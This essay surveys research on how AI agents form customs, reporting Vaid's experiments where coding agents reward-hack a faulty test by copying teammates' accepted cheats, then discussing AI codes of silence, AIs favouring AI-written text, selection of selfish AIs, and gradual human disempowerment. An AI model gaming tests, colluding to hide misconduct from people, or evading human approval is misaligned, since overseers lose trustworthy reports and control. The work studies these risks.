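A record that warns agents about a cheat may also show them how to do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models.

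Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required. In many experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

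The table gives results from four of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments were set up somewhat differently, so only large differences between their results are informative.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **No teammates' work** | 7% |
| **Only honest work** | 4% |
| **A cheat that the system had accepted** | 94% |
| **An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed** | 68% |
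| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it** | 34% |

Agents that rarely cheated alone therefore nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. They had new evidence about what the group did and what the system tolerated, while the model and the rule in their instructions stayed the same. People also break rules more readily when they see others doing so with approval.

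When Vaid put agents in teams with an empty file, and so with no bad example to follow, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. In further experiments, Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated. Agents apparently took a description of the grading as permission to break the rule.

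Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But cheating spread on only one of the two problems Vaid gave the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how tempting the problem was, as well as the neighbours' influence.

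### Why rejecting a cheat helped little

A teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed. Rejecting the cheat removes that suggestion, but the agent can still read the code. Since every honest solution failed the faulty test, the cheat might be the only example of a program that passed. By Leibo and colleagues' definition, an agent follows a convention only if it copies a technique because others use it. Copying the technique because it works is learning a skill. Vaid's agents seem to have done both. They copied the same code much more often when the file marked it as accepted, but many copied it even when it didn't.

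In some experiments, agents also could not tell from a rejection which kind of conduct the group disapproved of, because a program assigned the labels automatically. It rejected honest code for failing the faulty test, just as it would have rejected a bad attempt at cheating. Even seeing honest teammates fail encouraged some cheating. With six such teammates, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty file.

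Warnings worked better if they came early. When agents saw one teammate's unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. A message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

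The habit of cheating carried over more within one agent than from one agent to the next. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Since the notes passed on little of the habit, people may be able to end some bad customs by switching to new agents. The customs may return if the agents' circumstances stay the same. After OpenAI erased its agents' forbidden messages in July 2026, new ones appeared within two days of the restart.

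More than 16,000 of Vaid's agents ran on the same model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests training can make a model resist a bad custom. But Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

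### Cultivating good customs

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law think AI agents will face similar choices without the "social fabric" of norms, reputation and law that gives people reasons for restraint. Even if developers train most agents well, those agents could lose business to the rest. Developers should therefore put as much effort into the conditions in which agents interact as into training each model.

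Imitation could quickly ruin such a fishery. Suppose ten boats share a lake with 600 fish. If each boat takes 10 a year, the remaining 500 fish produce 100 young and the population returns to 600. A boat that takes 20 looks more successful, so the others copy it. Once all ten take 20, the lake is empty by the fifth year, assuming that fewer fish produce fewer young.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a simulation of this kind for AI agents. In each round, agents use a shared resource, see how some of the others have done, and may punish one of them at their own expense. Each then proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes on the proposals. No outside authority enforces the winning rule, so it holds only if the agents choose to follow it and punish those who don't. Some models sustained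 cooperation better than others. In a version with simple programs instead of language models, cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off. (Other experiments have found that AI agents often punish the wrong players.)

Some researchers want AIs that can learn customs the way people do. An essay in Fortune (2024) attributes human progress less to rising intelligence than to the norms, rules and institutions that let people depend on one another. Another, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that collecting human values and locking them into a model will almost surely fail, because democratic societies keep changing through what their members do and believe, and an AI would need to take part in that process.

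Leibo and colleagues give a practical reason to agree, which is that no one can write down every rule of good conduct, such as how close to stand to a stranger. The rules also vary by setting, so behaviour that is right in a comedy club can be wrong in a school. They add that owners can decide only how their assistants behave in private. Someone might program an assistant to use racist slurs at home, but when it talks to other people or their assistants, what is acceptable depends on the group's norms. They would even like AI companions to object mildly when their users break the norms of the wider society.

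Vaid's experiments expose a weakness in this approach. An AI that learns customs from its surroundings will learn bad ones too. The agents that cheated had looked at what their teammates did and what the system accepted, and behaved accordingly. It would be safer to train AIs to keep a few rules whatever others do, and let them learn manners, formats and other minor matters from the group. AIs that never break those rules could also act as a committed minority for good conduct, particularly if they warn others early.

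### Customs that leave people out

AIs with excellent customs might still treat people badly, because shared conventions and the shunning of cheats both serve those who take part. AIs will adopt a common format if it makes their own deals easier, even if people can't read it. Merchants shun a trader listed as a cheat because they expect to be cheated too. But an AI that cheats only people may be honest with other AIs, which then have no reason of their own to avoid it.

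The judge could accept complaints from people, and AIs could make it a custom to shun any AI that owed people damages. But the threat of exclusion can also support harmful customs. If AIs expected others to shun any AI that reported misconduct to people, keeping quiet would be safer. Criminal gangs have long kept such codes of silence. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that social approval and disapproval can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

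AIs might put people at a disadvantage without being hostile to them. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, who asked AI assistants to choose between comparable products or academic papers based on descriptions written by people or by AIs. The assistants tended to favour the items with AI-written descriptions, and did so more than human judges. If AIs increasingly decide which applications and offers get read, then to compete, people may need an AI to write for them.

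People have considerable influence over AI customs now because they own the marketplaces, keep the records and can replace agents that behave badly. An essay from the Civitas Institute adds that many different people direct AI agents, so the agents vary more than one would expect from the small number of underlying models. But the naming game shows that a population can develop a preference that its members do not have individually, so giving each agent good instructions is not enough to ensure good customs.

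A custom is also harder to challenge than a law. Someone who loses a job under an unfair law can take the government to court or campaign for repeal. But if they lose it because thousands of hiring agents have picked up a preference from one another, there may be no one who chose that preference or has the authority to change it.

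## What people keep if the rules hold

When thousands of hiring agents pick up the same preference, nobody breaks the law, and the people they turn away have no one to sue. Something similar could happen on a much larger scale if companies and governments no longer needed people. People might then end up with little even if no AI ever seized power, courts enforced every contract and elections took place on time. The restraints on AIs would have worked, but the fourth premise of the case for many AIs, that the same restraints also protect people, would be false.

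### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen. By *disempowerment* they mean that people can no longer command meaningful resources or influence what happens. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
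3. If AIs do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that refuse to use them fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them, and where they already gain by harming people, AIs may help them do it more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying.
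6. If all these institutions drift the same way, people may eventually be unable to secure even food and shelter.

Businesses and governments have always depended on human work, so this dependence is easy to overlook. Bakeries make bread that workers like because workers spend their wages on it. Governments have schooled children partly because they wanted productive taxpayers and capable soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours. A government with AI police and revenue from AI companies would depend less on its people's work and cooperation.

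Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, expects governments funded by AI revenue to neglect their citizens as oil-funded governments do. The paper exaggerates when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say. In *absolute* disempowerment, people cannot afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so public revenue that does not come from people's work does not always end their influence.

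A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

The argument explains how people could lose influence without any villain, but it does not show that they would let it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that usually accompany great social changes. Workers who expect to lose their wages could strike, and voters could elect parties that promise to slow automation. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence without resisting, but they would have to resist early, while employers still need their work. A country that slows automation alone may also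 fall behind its rivals.

### Failure with no single culprit

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and electricity begin to trade mostly with one another. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices and give their former workers generous retirement packages. Regulators cannot show harm, since under competition law they judge companies largely by how well consumers do. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

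In other versions of the story, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or the banks automate too. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards whichever company or AI produces more. Critch therefore thinks fixing or switching off one AI might not help, since another could take its place. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, for instance through agreements between companies.

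Critics of the story asked how it could happen if every company's AI served its shareholders. Shareholders who were running out of food would presumably tell their AIs to grow more. Competition may force companies to invest efficiently, but it does not determine who gets the profits.

A possible answer is that shareholders lose control through many small decisions. Suppose a company's board meets its AI chief executive every week, but holds fewer meetings over time because they slow the company down. It would prefer that it and all its competitors kept meeting their AIs weekly. Each shortcut departs slightly from what the board wants. If each of 1,000 successive decisions preserved 99.9 per cent of the board's intentions, and nobody corrected the errors, only about 37 per cent would remain (0.999^1000). The critics still have a strong point about the story's ending, because hunger is easy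 to notice, but the board is less likely to notice that it has stopped making the important decisions.

### Selection and drift among AIs

Competition also affects which AIs exist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, so AIs that gain and keep more resources will spread, even if nobody intended to build selfish ones. Selfishness here means expanding AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people develop a more intelligent successor whose workings they understand less well.

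How fast this happens depends on how much AIs give up by serving people. Suppose AIs that serve people start with 99 per cent of all AI-run resources, and the other AIs' resources grow by 10 per cent a year.

| Annual growth of AIs that serve people | Years until the others hold half |
|---|---|
| **9.9%** | About 5,000 |
| **9%** | About 500 |
| **5%** | About 100 |

An AI that gave people 1 per cent of its income and reinvested the rest would grow at 9.9 per cent a year instead of 10, so giving this much would hardly matter for thousands of years. Other kinds of service may slow growth much more. An AI that waits for a person to approve each decision might well grow half as fast as one that doesn't. If all AIs grew faster, those that don't wait would catch up even sooner. At growth rates of 100 per cent a year for them and 50 per cent for the AIs that wait, they would hold half the wealth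 after 16 years.

Penalties can stop the process. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows with a mathematical model that if AIs that keep more for themselves spread faster, good behaviour lasts only while someone reliably penalises those AIs. Regulators could penalise them, and so could customers who leave or developers who retire a faulty model. To stop the process in the last row of the table, penalties would have to take about 4.5 per cent of the selfish AIs' resources a year on average. If inspectors caught one in five of these AIs each year, each one caught would have to lose about 23 per cent of what it owned.

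AIs' values could also change without competition. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that AIs will keep learning from one another and revising their opinions. Even if these changes are random, almost all of them will lead away from human values, just as a random change to a good recipe usually spoils it.

In a minor case in 2023, AIs picked up a pattern from one another's words. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it online, and developers trained later models on text that included them. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies could then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers were able to suppress it because its behaviour was conspicuous. A slow change in what AIs consider reasonable might be much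 harder to detect.

### Room to correct mistakes

A world of many AIs gives developers more chances to find and correct such changes, while the makers of a single all-powerful AI get only one. Millidge thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 safe without ever seeing a model like it. In practice, developers found methods that worked reasonably well through several years of trial and error with weaker models.

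This is probably the best argument for many AIs, but it works only if people survive the mistake, notice it and can still replace the AI. People would easily survive gradual disempowerment, but they may not notice it or still be able to replace the AIs. Each step may look like an improvement, with cheaper goods and quicker public services. By the time people regret the result, they may depend on the AIs for food and electricity.

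People would also have their own AIs, which could read proposed laws, monitor their owners' investments, bargain with companies and organise campaigns with other people's AIs. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such delegates, because people alone may be too slow to keep up. The delegates would have to be capable, since owners of weaker agents in Anthropic's experimental market got worse deals and hardly noticed. Even an excellent delegate needs something to bargain with, such as its owner's votes, property or work.

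*How to Count AIs* emphasises votes, which will still let people elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar described how votes might come to matter less. In her scenario, parties help select candidates using AI systems from large technology companies, which favour candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete by promising better benefits. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and what to invest in.

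Hadshar acknowledged that almost everyone would lose influence in such a world and so has a reason to prevent it. But change might be too fast or too hard to see for people to act together. She suggested that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to the best AI, so that the executive branch is not the only part of government that can keep up.

### Living on what people own

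People could still live on what they own if their work no longer paid enough to live on, which could happen despite comparative advantage. Suppose a person reinvests all the returns on their capital, and it grows by 5 per cent a year while the economy grows by 15 per cent.

| Years | Person's capital, compared with the start | Size of the economy, compared with the start | Part of the original share that remains |
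|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 1.6 times | 4 times | 40% |
| **20** | 2.7 times | 16 times | 16% |
| **40** | 7 times | 268 times | 2.6% |

After 20 years, the person is about 2.7 times richer and holds about one-sixth of their original share. Someone who spent the returns would be no richer and would hold about one-sixteenth of their original share.

An investor could avoid this decline by owning a share of everything, but *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) explains why that is difficult. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and controlled politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories too. But most growth was in new kinds of business, which founders often built from small beginnings. Today's investors likewise cannot buy a share of every start-up, and AIs that earn money could found their own companies.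 Even if people owned the companies, the AIs running them would know far more about the business and could make most of the decisions.

Small losses would add up. Suppose each round of growth replaced nearly all the old wealth. If existing owners captured 99 per cent of the new wealth in each round, they would hold half of the total after 69 rounds. If they captured half, they would hold 3 per cent after five rounds. Millidge still expects most people to live far better than they do now for a long time.

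*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* seems to disagree, since it argues that AI will strengthen those who already have power. Both could be right if owning factories and data centres matters more than ever but many of today's owners hold assets that matter less.

Many people own almost nothing. Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022, even through funds. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mainly ordinary houses that would contribute little to an automated economy. Rich investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

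A large part of the population would therefore need redistribution to live off what they own. Trammell thinks redistribution could become politically easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Voters also tend to consider inherited wealth less deserved than wages. The proposed remedy is a steep tax on large fortunes, especially inherited ones, with subsidies for people who inherit little.

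Moving capital abroad would become easier too. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. Governments would have to agree on a common tax, and a country that refused might soon outgrow the rest.

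### When a small share is enough

The person in the example has one-sixth of their original share but is 2.7 times richer. Whether that is enough depends partly on prices. If AIs bid up the prices of food and energy by 8 per cent a year relative to other goods, the person's capital will buy about 43 per cent less food and energy after 20 years than it did at the start.

Owners whose share shrinks can also lose the power to block changes. Suppose a family owns 30 per cent of a company whose rules can change only if three-quarters of the shares vote in favour. The family can veto any change. If its holding falls to 5 per cent, the other shareholders can rewrite the rules against its wishes, perhaps to stop paying it dividends. In an election that gives each person one vote, a smaller share of wealth does not reduce a person's voting power in this way, as long as the election still decides who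 governs.

Mohseni uses the same bargaining model to work out how small a share people could accept. Suppose people once had all the world's resources, and AI makes the resources people hold s times as productive. People are then as well off as before with a share of 1/s. If s is 16, they need only about 6 per cent, which supports the claim that a small part of a huge economy would be plenty.

The harder problem is why AIs that did not care about people would leave them that much. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce with all the resources but no human help. If it instead gives people a share x and gets their help in return, it produces 1 − x of its full output. The deal benefits the AI only if

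1 − x > θ.

For people to get more than one-sixteenth, θ must therefore be below 15/16, or about 94 per cent. An AI that needs people for a tenth of its output could gain from such a deal, but one that needs them for only a hundredth could not. An AI that does not need people at all could gain only if they could otherwise make it lose more than one-sixteenth of its output by refusing to cooperate or fighting back.

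Even a peaceful bargain that leaves both sides better off than no deal could leave people worse off than they were before AI. If talks failed, AIs might take land and energy or outbid people for them, so people might accept a poor offer to avoid something worse. This bargaining model treats all AIs as one party and includes no courts, so it does not rule out the possibility that many separate AIs would protect people's property because they needed the same law for themselves.

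A small share is also less dangerous if people can recover from a bad decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic way to regain it. By this standard, pensioners who own little but can still vote out a government are in a much better position than rich people who cannot.

Not everyone thinks people should keep control. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a possible future in which people and AIs peacefully come to share power, to the benefit of both. Someone who mainly wants people to be safe and prosperous might accept this. But people would need enough power to stop the AIs from ending the arrangement later.

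### What the data could show

No single figure can tell a secure small share from one that others can take away, but several together might.

| Measure | Sign that the share is secure | Sign that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour's share of income** | It falls, but most households gain income from capital | It falls, and household incomes fall with it |
| **Public revenue** | Much of it still comes from the population at large | Most of it comes from a few AI companies |
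| **Enforcement** | Many officials can refuse an unlawful order | A few people control the AIs that carry out orders |

Labour's share of American output stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century in the data Kulveit and colleagues used. They suggest also measuring AI's share of output, separately from labour and capital. A fall in labour's share would not by itself show that AI caused it, since profits can rise faster than pay for many reasons.

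A government's total revenue can stay the same while its sources change. Suppose a government raises 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from companies. If AI halves the first amount and triples the second, the total is still 100, but people's share falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Public services might look the same for years, but a tax strike by the public would withhold only half as much revenue as before.

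Control of enforcement may be the most important measure and the hardest to quantify. One way is to estimate how many people would have to cooperate for a government to carry out an illegal order. If closing the opposition's offices once took 10,000 police officers and now takes 50 people with access to the right AIs, voters have lost much of their protection, even if the law and their pensions haven't changed.
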